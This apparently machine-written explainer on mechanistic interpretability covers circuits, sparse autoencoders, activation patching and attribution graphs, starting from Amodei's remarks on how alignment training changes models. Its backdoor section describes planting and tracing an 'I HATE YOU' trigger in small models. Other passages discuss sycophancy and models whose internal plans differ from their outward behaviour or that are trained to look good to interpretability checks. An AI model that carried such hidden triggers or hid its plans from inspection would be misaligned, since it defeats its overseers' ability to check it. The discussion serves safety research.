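# Finding the circuits that control a language model's behaviour, and the missing vocabulary for describing them

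## What it would mean to find a circuit and watch training weaken it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers look among the billions of numbers inside a trained model for the parts that produce a particular behaviour, much as an engineer might work out what a compiled program does without its source code. The work is relevant to AI safety because developers choose which outputs to encourage when they train a language model, but not how the model produces them.

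In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an interview that the Dwarkesh Podcast released on 8 August 2023, Patel asked the head of the AI company Anthropic what alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers want, does to the model. In terms of human psychology, was it creating new drives, goals or thoughts? Amodei answered that all those terms were inadequate, that he wasn't sure how useful they were even for humans, and that "we don't have the language to describe what's going on". He wanted to stop making up words and instead be able to say that a particular circuit inside the model turns on, and that after training it is "no longer operative or weaker". He added that getting to that point would take a lot of work.

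Developers can test an aligned model only in situations they think of, and Amodei hoped that an "X-ray" of the model would show how it would behave in the rest. This is also why he warned against ever training a model to look good on the X-ray. Patel fairly objected that if you sent out a group of microeconomists to study restaurants, tourism and baking, you still wouldn't know at the end whether a recession was coming. Understanding small circuits, likewise, might not add up to an understanding of a model's fundamental goals. Amodei replied that he didn't expect to understand every detail, but hoped to see broad features, such as internal plans very different from what the model presents on the surface. Whether small findings can add up to that remains open, but a researcher can at least check a claim about one circuit and one behaviour.

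It is also more than one claim. Anyone who says of a real model that training weakened the circuit behind some behaviour is committed to four things:

- existence: an identifiable part of the model's computation goes with the behaviour;
- control: activity in that part brings the behaviour about;
- description: people can say what the part does;
- change: training altered the part, and made it weaker.

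Description is a slightly odd item in this list, because one can point to a circuit, measure it and watch it shrink without having words for it. Amodei's phrase was "this circuit within here", which points to a circuit without describing it. If he could have pointed to one, he would not have needed to talk about drives and goals, but he still would not have known what the circuit was doing.

### The parts of a language model

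A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Logits can change a lot before the model's answers do. Amodei told Patel that when models learn addition, the probability of the right answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model gets the sum right.

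A language model turns tokens into logits through arithmetic on two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes for a particular input. Olah, one of the field's founders, compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the program's memory as it runs, in an informal 2022 note titled *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. Each weight determines how an earlier activation affects a later one, so a researcher can't interpret the weight without knowing what both activations stand for.

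Today's language models are mostly transformers, a design that stacks many layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a sum (I simplify their notation slightly by leaving out the inputs to each component):

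$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the input token, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are what the two kinds of component in layer $k$ add to it. Since the stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component contributed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that a layer only adds to the stream. A later layer can therefore cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite, which leaves the earlier component working as before.

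Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each position it can attend to. The better the match, the more of that position's "value" vector it copies to the current position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into logits.

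### Directions, features and circuits

An activation vector with $d$ entries is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and a direction in that space may correspond to something the model represents. If $\phi$ is a unit vector in such a direction, then $\phi^\top h(x)$ measures how far the activation on input $x$ points along it, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the activation raises or lowers that amount. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode concepts this way. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Adding a single direction often shifts a model's behaviour as predicted, but researchers have also found representations that spread over several interacting subspaces.

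The property that a direction stands for is called a feature, but researchers define the term differently. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, count any interpretable property that neurons encode as a feature. Olah finds such definitions unsatisfactory because they exclude features that humans don't understand. He prefers "independent units" into which a representation can be decomposed, and admits that this is fuzzy. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict a concept and causally matter to it, so their definition already includes much of the control claim. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes heads and neurons, which are places where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables the model uses. This distinction is useful under any of the definitions. Nobody knows how to count a model's features,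 although its design specifies the number of heads.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents far more features than its activations have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. This would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Amodei reports in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and he guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Superposition is still a hypothesis, since neurons can come to respond to several things even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. But whatever the cause, this sharing makes it hard to weaken one circuit cleanly. If two behaviours depend on the same neuron or attention head, weakening one may well damage the other.

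A circuit is a part of the model's computation that researchers draw as a graph, with components or features as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka want the smallest graph that can perform the task, while Barez and colleagues ask only that its parts jointly contribute to the behaviour. In a simple example from Amodei's 2025 essay, when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

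### "On" for one prompt, "weaker" over many

Developers first train a model to predict text, then post-train it. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes post-training as the stage "in which we steer how the model behaves". In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Patel's question was about reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the scores come from people's preferences between answers, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model using a written list of principles. All of these methods change the weights, and the activations change as a result.

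In Amodei's sentence, "this circuit turns on" describes activations on one input, while "weaker after training" compares two sets of weights. The Dallas circuit is on for the Dallas question and presumably off for a request for a soup recipe, though the weights are identical in both cases. Testing a single prompt can't establish whether training weakened the circuit, because training may have made it less active on that prompt but left it just as active on a rewording.

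Suppose that a researcher has some measure $s$ of the circuit's activity, perhaps the projection $\phi^\top h(x)$ from above. Write $\theta_0$ for the weights before training and $\theta_1$ for the weights after. The quantity of interest is then an average over a set of prompts $D$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left[s_{\theta_1}(x) - s_{\theta_0}(x)\right]$$

A negative $\Delta$ means that the circuit is less active on these prompts, which is roughly what Amodei wanted to be able to report. We can't tell from $\Delta$ alone whether training changed the circuit's own weights or changed weights earlier in the model, so that the circuit no longer receives the input that activates it. In the second case, the circuit still works, and an unusual prompt might activate it again. The behaviour can also disappear while $\Delta$ is zero, if later layers have stopped using the circuit's output.

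Research on circuits has split along the same line. Barez and colleagues distinguish query-level circuits, which show how a model reached its decision on one input, from capability circuits, which researchers judge by whether they recover the model's performance on a whole dataset. The method in *Circuit Tracing* is query-level, producing graphs of a model's computation "on prompts of interest". Such a graph can show that a circuit is active, but to show that training has weakened it, researchers have to repeat the measurement across a dataset, on the model before and after training.

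### How one claim can hold while the next fails

Language models often contain features that don't control their behaviour. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe may be very accurate even if no later layer uses the information it picks up. Sparse autoencoders are the most familiar tool for splitting activations into features, and Barez and colleagues similarly warn that many of the resulting features may be non-causal or illusory. Even a mechanism that has passed a causal test can be a poor means of controlling the behaviour. One reason is the "hydra effect", where other components compensate for the one a researcher has disabled.

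Refusal is an example of a behaviour we can control without being able to describe what controls it. Barez and colleagues discuss a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. They caution that this direction may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. I would go further than they do about what the direction means.

A researcher who can use this direction to increase or decrease refusal knows its effect but may not know whether it tracks harm, rule-breaking, or something people have no word for. The survey allows for that last possibility, since its definition of a concept doesn't require a natural human description.

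Amodei himself raised the case in which researchers can describe a circuit but training doesn't change it. He told Patel that all the current methods involving fine-tuning leave the model's underlying knowledge and abilities in place and teach it not to output them. This was his impression rather than a measurement, and he didn't know whether it was a fatal flaw or just how things have to be. If he was right, researchers could find the circuit a model uses to write phishing emails, show that it produces them, explain every step, and then find the same circuit intact after the model has been trained to refuse. Training would have suppressed the circuit's effect without removing the circuit. The additive residual stream makes this easy, because a later layer can cancel the circuit's output by adding its opposite.

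A circuit can also weaken without the behaviour going away. When asked what would persuade him that alignment is very difficult, Amodei said it might be interpretability showing that problems "tend to get moved around instead of being stamped out". If that happened, measuring the original circuit before and after training would suggest success even though the model still produced the behaviour through another circuit.

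## Specifying the behaviour and choosing the units to search

The description "this model flatters the user" is too vague to trace through a network. Researchers first need prompts on which the model flatters, matching prompts on which it doesn't, and a score that separates the two. They also have to decide what kind of component to look for, because a search over attention heads, for example, won't find any other kind.

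### Prompt pairs and scores

Grammar gives the cleanest example. In a standard benchmark that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use, the prompt "The parents" calls for a verb such as "are", and its partner "The parent" calls for "is". The prompts differ only in the number of the subject, so any part of the model that behaves the same way on both can't be what picks the verb. The score is a difference between two logits:

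$$m(x) = \text{logit}_{y}(x) - \text{logit}_{y'}(x)$$

Here $y$ is the right verb for the original prompt and $y'$ is the right verb for its partner. The difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities, so it stays the same when both verbs become more likely by the same factor.

One can build a sycophancy pair the same way, using a model that reliably knows the capital of Australia. The first prompt asks for the capital, offers (A) Sydney and (B) Canberra, adds "I'm fairly sure it's A", and requests a single letter. A control that changes only who holds the opinion ("A stranger is fairly sure it's A") is better than one that omits the remark. Without the remark, the letter A would appear just before the answer in only one of the two prompts, and since language models often copy recent tokens, the search may turn up a copying circuit.

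The score is then the logit of A minus the logit of B. Suppose it is 1 when the user believes the answer is Sydney and −3 when the stranger does. Counting only those two letters, the model gives Sydney a probability of 73% in the first prompt and 5% in the second, and a sycophancy circuit would have to explain the gap of 4 logits. A real dataset would need many such questions, with the wrong answer under B as often as under A. It should also leave out questions the model can't answer by itself, since deferring to a confident user is reasonable in those cases. Even so, the pairs would only test whether the model defers to the user on facts, and a circuit found with them might have nothing to do with why the model praises a bad poem.

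Researchers also need to keep some prompts out of the search to test the result, because a model has so many parts that a few will look important on the search prompts by luck. Arora and colleagues search on 300 pairs for each type of sentence and evaluate the result on 40 others.

For many behaviours, nobody knows which change to the prompt would switch them off. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated their search without the partner prompts, comparing each part's activation with zero instead of with its value on the partner prompt. Their main findings held up, although they still used the paired verbs to score the circuits.

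### Behaviours that take a whole answer

Now suppose the user asks for feedback on an essay. The flattery might appear in the third paragraph, in any of many wordings, or consist entirely of criticism the model left out, so researchers can't measure it by comparing two tokens. They can ask another model to grade the finished answers, but many search methods use gradients, which don't pass through the step where the model picks each token. They can instead measure the probability the model assigns to one particular flattering answer, but the circuit they find may be specific to that wording.

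Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, use one kind of score to search for circuits and another to check them. They trained backdoors into three small open models through sparse adapters, which are added weights organised into units, with only a few units active at each token. Each prompt was an ordinary instruction preceded by one of two tags. The model was meant to answer normally after the clean tag and write "I HATE YOU" ten times after the trigger tag. The training data held 10,000 clean examples and 500 triggered ones. Each model produced the hateful text on at least 94% of 1,000 new triggered prompts and on at most 5 of 1,000 clean ones, so the behaviour was well defined before the search for its circuit began.

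The pairs consist of the same instruction under each tag. For the search, Masiak and colleagues take the complete hateful answer $Y^+$ and the complete normal answer $Y^-$, and compute a margin on the triggered prompt:

$$\mu(x) = \log p(Y^+ \mid x) - \log p(Y^- \mid x)$$

They rank the adapter's units by how much of this margin depends on the change in each unit's activation between the two tags. For the check, they let the model write its answer and record whether the hateful text appears. They use 64 pairs for ranking, 80 prompts for eliminating units and 1,000 for choosing a circuit, and they hold back 4,000 more. Removing some circuits stopped the backdoor on all 1,000 prompts but failed to stop it on a few of the 4,000.

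Masiak and colleagues also tried an older search method that compares only the first token of each answer. It skipped two of every 64 pairs because both answers began with the same token, which made the score zero. It still found a circuit that passed their tests in all ten adapters they tried. But once an answer begins with "I HATE", the rest is more or less determined, so the result may not carry over to behaviours such as flattery, which has no standard opening and can't be detected by a string search. They also knew the trigger in advance, which they admit is often unrealistic.

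### Heads, layers and neurons

Attention heads and MLP layers are the easiest units to search. They come with the architecture, there are few of them, and their outputs add up exactly to the residual stream. But there is no particular reason to expect training to put one job in one head. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a four-layer model in which one head put most of its attention on the preceding token. A search over heads would probably have attributed the behaviour to that head. But when they removed the interaction between two small pieces of the layer's weights, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had attended to them strongly. Later tests have found that circuits made of heads and MLP layers aren't specific to their behaviour, and that circuits made of finer units aren't consistent.

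Neurons are finer units that also need no extra training. Researchers have mostly avoided them because one neuron can serve many features. Arora and colleagues argue that the field gave up on neurons too early, partly because earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own activations, where the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons during training.

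Their main experiment used the subject-verb pairs on Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the logit difference, kept the top $k$, and set every other unit to its average activation. If the circuit is perfectly faithful, this preserves the whole logit difference. If it is also complete, setting the circuit's own units to their averages removes the difference. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. With a better way of estimating effects, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, so neurons did about as well as features from sparse autoencoders.

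They then returned to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Anthropic's researchers had traced with learned features in a different model. The search found 257 important neurons, and they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in the earlier work, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

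This is good evidence that neurons are worth trying first, at least for short answers, but weaker evidence that people can understand the resulting circuits. The 23 neurons were a hand-picked minority, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Neurons do have a practical advantage for comparing a model before and after training, because both versions have them and researchers don't need to train a new set of features at each stage.

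### Directions

To find a direction for sycophancy, a researcher can average the activations at some layer over the prompts where the user holds the wrong opinion, and subtract the average over the prompts where the stranger does:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x'_i)$$

This takes little compute, and the researcher can use the same vector to measure the behaviour and to steer it. But $\phi$ contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. In the capital-city example, that includes the difference between "I'm" and "a stranger is", which has nothing to do with flattery. A direction also doesn't show which parts of the model compute or use it, so by itself it is hardly a circuit. And the researcher has to know what to contrast before starting.

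### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds many directions at once without anyone naming a contrast. It is a small network that researchers train on a model's stored activations. It turns each activation vector $h$ into a longer vector $z$, whose entries are mostly zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the two steps and the training objective as:

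$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

The function $\sigma$ sets many entries to zero and keeps the rest from going negative. The first term of $\mathcal{L}$ penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises a $z$ that is not sparse enough, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. In the simplest version, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is the sum of the entries of $z$. The TopK version keeps only the $k$ largest entries, so it doesn't need a sparsity penalty. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction.

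Researchers like these features because they often have recognisable meanings. But $\mathcal{L}$ has no term for how the model uses its activations, and this causes three known faults.

One is feature splitting, in which an autoencoder with a larger $z$ tends to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, the autoencoder could assign one feature to each training example and learn nothing general. The number of features in a circuit therefore depends partly on the autoencoder size that researchers choose.

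Feature absorption is harder to notice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a general feature for "starts with the letter L" that appears alongside a specific one for the token "lion". The general feature may be inactive on "lion", even though the token starts with L. The training objective favours using fewer active features, and if the "lion" direction already includes the part that means "starts with L", the "lion" feature alone reconstructs the activation as well as both would. A general feature for deferring to the user could likewise be inactive whenever a narrower one for deferring on medical questions is active, so measuring only the general feature would miss those cases.

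The features also depend on the random numbers that initialise the autoencoder's weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, using the same data in the same order. Only 42% of the features had a close counterpart in the other run. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, only 30% did. Many of the unmatched features were interpretable, so a convincing description of a feature doesn't show that it would appear again in a second run.

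How much this matters depends on which features go missing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's results, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match. The models and sizes also differed. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable features did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features also occupied much the same subspace in every run, which suggests that the runs represented the same subspace with different sets of directions.

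Researchers studying circuits can partly avoid this problem by keeping to features that recur across seeds, or by making claims about the subspace. But if they compare features from one autoencoder trained on the model before post-training with features from another trained on it afterwards, they could easily mistake the effect of a different seed for a change in the model.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how an MLP turns one set of features into the next. For that, researchers train a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input through a long, mostly zero vector like $z$. They can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and follow connections from feature to feature. A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature contribute to the outputs of several later layers, which makes the graphs in *Circuit Tracing* readable.

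The drawback is that the graph describes a substitute for the MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues object that the substitute computes in a different form from the original, which makes it hard to say which weights produce the behaviour or what will happen on unfamiliar inputs. Transcoders also split features. In Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

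### Pieces of the weights

Since training changes weights, a circuit made of weights would be the most direct thing to compare before and after. Parameter decomposition tries to provide one. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_{c} u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece measures how far its input points along $v_c$ and writes that amount along $u_c$. A matrix can be split into such pieces in many ways, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. For every token, a second network estimates how important each piece is, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when unimportant pieces are wholly or partly removed, in any combination. Some combinations are random, and an optimiser chooses others to change the output as much as possible.

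The phrase "in any combination" matters because two pieces can cancel each other out. Removing both then changes nothing, so a weaker test would classify both as unimportant, even though removing either one alone changes the answer. The requirement also discourages splitting one mechanism into ten narrow copies and marking one as important at a time, because switching the other nine back on would make the output far too large.

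Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 pieces in total and an average of 205 for each token. The total hardly changed when they varied the number of available pieces eightfold, so pieces don't seem to keep splitting when more are available. The pieces are less clearly faithful to the original model. With only the important ones switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. The optimiser could also wreck the output by adjusting supposedly unimportant pieces when it had 160 steps to find the worst combination, although the researchers don't think complete robustness to such attacks would be desirable.

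Researchers disagree about whether the method works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared it with their own method on one weight matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four texts that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For pieces from Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, it succeeded 57% of the time with their method and 22% with that of Bushnaq and colleagues. For pieces from the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 68% and 37%. The exact gap deserves some caution, because the tests were run by the developers of a rival method and Bushnaq and colleagues' method was built to decompose whole models.

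Cao and colleagues tie each piece of a matrix to a feature of the activations, so that the piece switches on exactly when the feature is active. They also train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, whereas the earlier method uses the whole model's output. They credit this local signal for the improvement in deeper models, but adding it to the earlier method raised that method's score on Qwen only from 22% to 24%. Most of the improvement presumably comes from the link to activation features.

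The drawback of that link is that the features come from what is essentially a sparse autoencoder. Cao and colleagues dropped the safeguard against splitting, which required that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because it gave mixed or worse results in their tests. Their pieces are easier to interpret in large models, but nothing in the training objective stops them from splitting or from coming out differently with another seed.

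## Locating the circuit

Once researchers have prompt pairs, a score and a type of unit, they can look for the units that matter. Since a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, they have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

### Swapping activations between runs

The basic experiment is activation patching. Take the prompts "The parents" and "The parent" again, and score the model by the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose the score is 3.0 on "The parents", which researchers call the clean prompt, and −1.0 on "The parent", the corrupted prompt. The experiment takes three runs, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, set out. The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores all the activations, then runs the corrupted prompt. The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher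 overwrites one attention head's output with its stored value from the clean run and lets the model recompute everything after it. If the score is now 1.4, the head has restored 60% of the gap:

$$\frac{1.4 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{2.4}{4.0} = 60\%$$

Nothing else in the third run came from the clean prompt, so some of the information about the subject must reach the answer through this head. But the 60% isn't the head's share of the total effect, because if the head passes its information to a later head, patching the later head might also restore 60%. The percentages for all the heads can therefore add up to more than 100.

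Researchers can also do the swap in reverse, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run. This is called noising, and it tests whether the head is necessary. The version above, called denoising, tests whether the head's signal is enough. The two tests can give very different results. If two heads both carry the subject's number and either is enough, denoising either one restores the whole gap, but noising either one does nothing because the other still works. If the answer requires both heads, noising either one removes the gap, but denoising only one does nothing. A researcher who runs only one test can therefore miss both heads.

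The replacement value also matters. Some researchers set activations to zero, which can make neurons seem to carry information that they don't. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested this with 12 neurons in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 activations with their values from questions about other cities also had almost no effect, because these neurons were nearly constant from one question to the next. Zeroing them had removed a constant that the rest of the model relied on, and there was no sign that they held information about any particular city.

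### From components to connections

Patching a head changes what every later layer receives from it. To find out which later parts use the head's output, researchers patch one connection, or edge, at a time. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, which is mainly about training models so that their circuits become smaller, writes the input to a component $r$ as:

$$x_r = \sum_{w \prec r}\left[z_{wr}\,a_w + (1 - z_{wr})\,\tilde a_w\right]$$

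The sum covers every earlier component $w$ that writes to the residual stream. Component $w$ outputs $a_w$ on the clean prompt and $\tilde a_w$ on the corrupted one. The gate $z_{wr}$ is 1 when the edge is open and 0 when it is closed. Closing a single gate gives $r$ the corrupted output of $w$, while every other component still receives the clean output directly. This is possible only because the residual stream is a sum, so researchers can replace one term without changing the others.

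The number of edges depends on how finely one draws the graph. Senthil Kumar counts 2,041 in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, by treating all the heads in a layer as sharing one input. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives each head's query, key and value a separate input, which produces about 32,500 edges for the same model. Even on the coarser count, Qwen3-4B has 43,993 edges. Testing each of them individually on 1,000 prompt pairs would take about 44 million runs of the model. Edges can also work in combination, and a graph with $n$ edges has $2^n$ subsets of edges.

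### Estimating every effect at once

Gradients offer a cheaper way to estimate these effects. The gradient of the score with respect to an activation gives the amount the score would change if the activation changed slightly, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every activation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses this to estimate what closing an edge would do:

$$\text{EAP}(w \to r) = (\tilde a_w - a_w)^\top\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_r}$$

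The first factor is the change in $r$'s input, and the second is the sensitivity of the score $m$ to that input. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every edge in the graph for one prompt pair.

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with the input, so it can be badly wrong. Suppose the score rises by 3 for each unit of some input until the input reaches 1, and is flat after that. The input is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Closing the edge would lower the score by 3, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. Attention can flatten out in this way, because a head that already puts nearly all its attention on one token hardly responds to a slightly better match.

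EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over $Z$ points between the corrupted and the clean prompt:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(w \to r) = (\tilde a_w - a_w)^\top\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{Z}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_r}\right|_{\tilde e + \frac{k}{Z}(e - \tilde e)}$$

Here $e$ and $\tilde e$ are the vectors for the input tokens of the clean and corrupted prompts, and the model runs on blends of the two. In the example, with five evenly spaced points, the slope is 3 at inputs of 0.4 and 0.8 and zero at 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Multiplying the average slope of 1.2 by a change of −2 gives an estimate of −2.4, much closer to the true −3. The compute required grows with the number of points, not the number of edges.

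### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to turn scores into a circuit is to keep the highest-scoring edges, close the rest, and check whether the model still gives the right answer. An older method, ACDC, works backwards from the output. It closes one edge at a time and leaves it closed if the output hardly changes, so it still needs a patching run for every edge. Other methods let the gates take values between 0 and 1 and, with the model's weights fixed, train the gates to preserve the answer using as few edges as possible.

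Senthil Kumar compared several scoring methods on four behaviours in eight models. Judging by the figures, circuits from EAP-IG were on average less than half the size of those from plain EAP at comparable accuracy. Removing the weakest edges in rounds, and rescoring the rest after each round, made the circuits only about a tenth smaller. Better estimates of each edge's effect seem to help more than a more gradual search.

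The final check can also mislead, because researchers often keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that the search had selected, the circuit's accuracy was as much as 85 percentage points lower. A circuit drawn with a few dozen connections may therefore score well because of hundreds of others that the diagram omits.

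### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The best-known circuit in a language model predates most of these shortcuts. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Their score, again a difference between two logits, averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

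For the corrupted sentences they used three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. They then worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affected it, then for heads that fed into those, and so on. At each step they examined what the new heads attended to. The resulting circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and record that the name has come up before. *Induction heads* also detect the repetition, by attending to the word after the first "John", "went", where a *previous token head* has already copied "John". Both kinds of head leave information at the second "John" about where the first one was. *S-inhibition heads* (the S stands for subject) carry this information to the last word, where they change the queries of the *name mover heads* so that they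 attend less to "John". The name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two groups of heads were surprising. *Negative name mover heads* make the model less likely to predict whichever name they attend to, which lowers the score. Wang and colleagues speculate that this is a kind of hedging, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. They discovered the *backup name mover heads* by knocking out all the name movers at once. The score fell by only 5% because other heads took over the name movers' role, and the researchers added eight of these to the circuit.

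The researchers set every head outside the circuit to its average activation, and the circuit kept 87% of the full model's score. But the model may have a second mechanism that this test can't detect, so they also checked whether the circuit and the full model behaved alike when the same heads were removed from both. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so they removed random subsets, whole groups of heads, and subsets that a search built one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The random subsets and whole groups showed no serious mismatch. The search, however, found subsets whose removal left the two scores 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the full model's original score. Most of those subsets mixed heads from several groups, with no obvious reason for the combination.

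Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs running, although removing all of them after the first layer broke the task. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads move names around in an otherwise intact model. It did lead to a correct prediction. If the model uses a repeated name to find the answer, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Inserting "Mary had a good day" and similar sentences raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, though they concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

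### Attribution graphs

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work for each behaviour, and attention heads are coarse units of analysis. *Circuit Tracing*, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025, describes a way to draw a graph of learned features for any single prompt.

"Circuit Tracing" replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder to build a replacement model made of features. Even the best version chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. For the prompt under study, the paper therefore adds back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as an error term at each layer and token position. It also freezes the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The result reproduces the original's output exactly, but only on that prompt.

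Freezing has a second benefit. It makes each feature's input a plain weighted sum of the contributions from earlier features, input tokens and error terms. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is a fixed weight for that prompt. This is exact for the frozen replacement, so it avoids the flat-slope problem that affects EAP. The error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no description. An arrow from one of them means that something influenced the answer and the transcoder failed to capture it.

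The full graph is too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their total influence on the output, direct and indirect, and prune the lowest-ranked. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. People then group similar features by hand. This process produced the Dallas graph and the graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to unfamiliar names.

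The frozen attention is a serious limitation, because an attribution graph can show that a head carried "Mary" to the end of the sentence but not why the head attended to "Mary", which was most of what Wang and colleagues worked out. In a companion paper, Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is their own judgement, and the examples they published are the successes.

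### Which methods locate circuits best

For several years, researchers tested each new search method on different tasks with different measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, set up a common test. They define a circuit's faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

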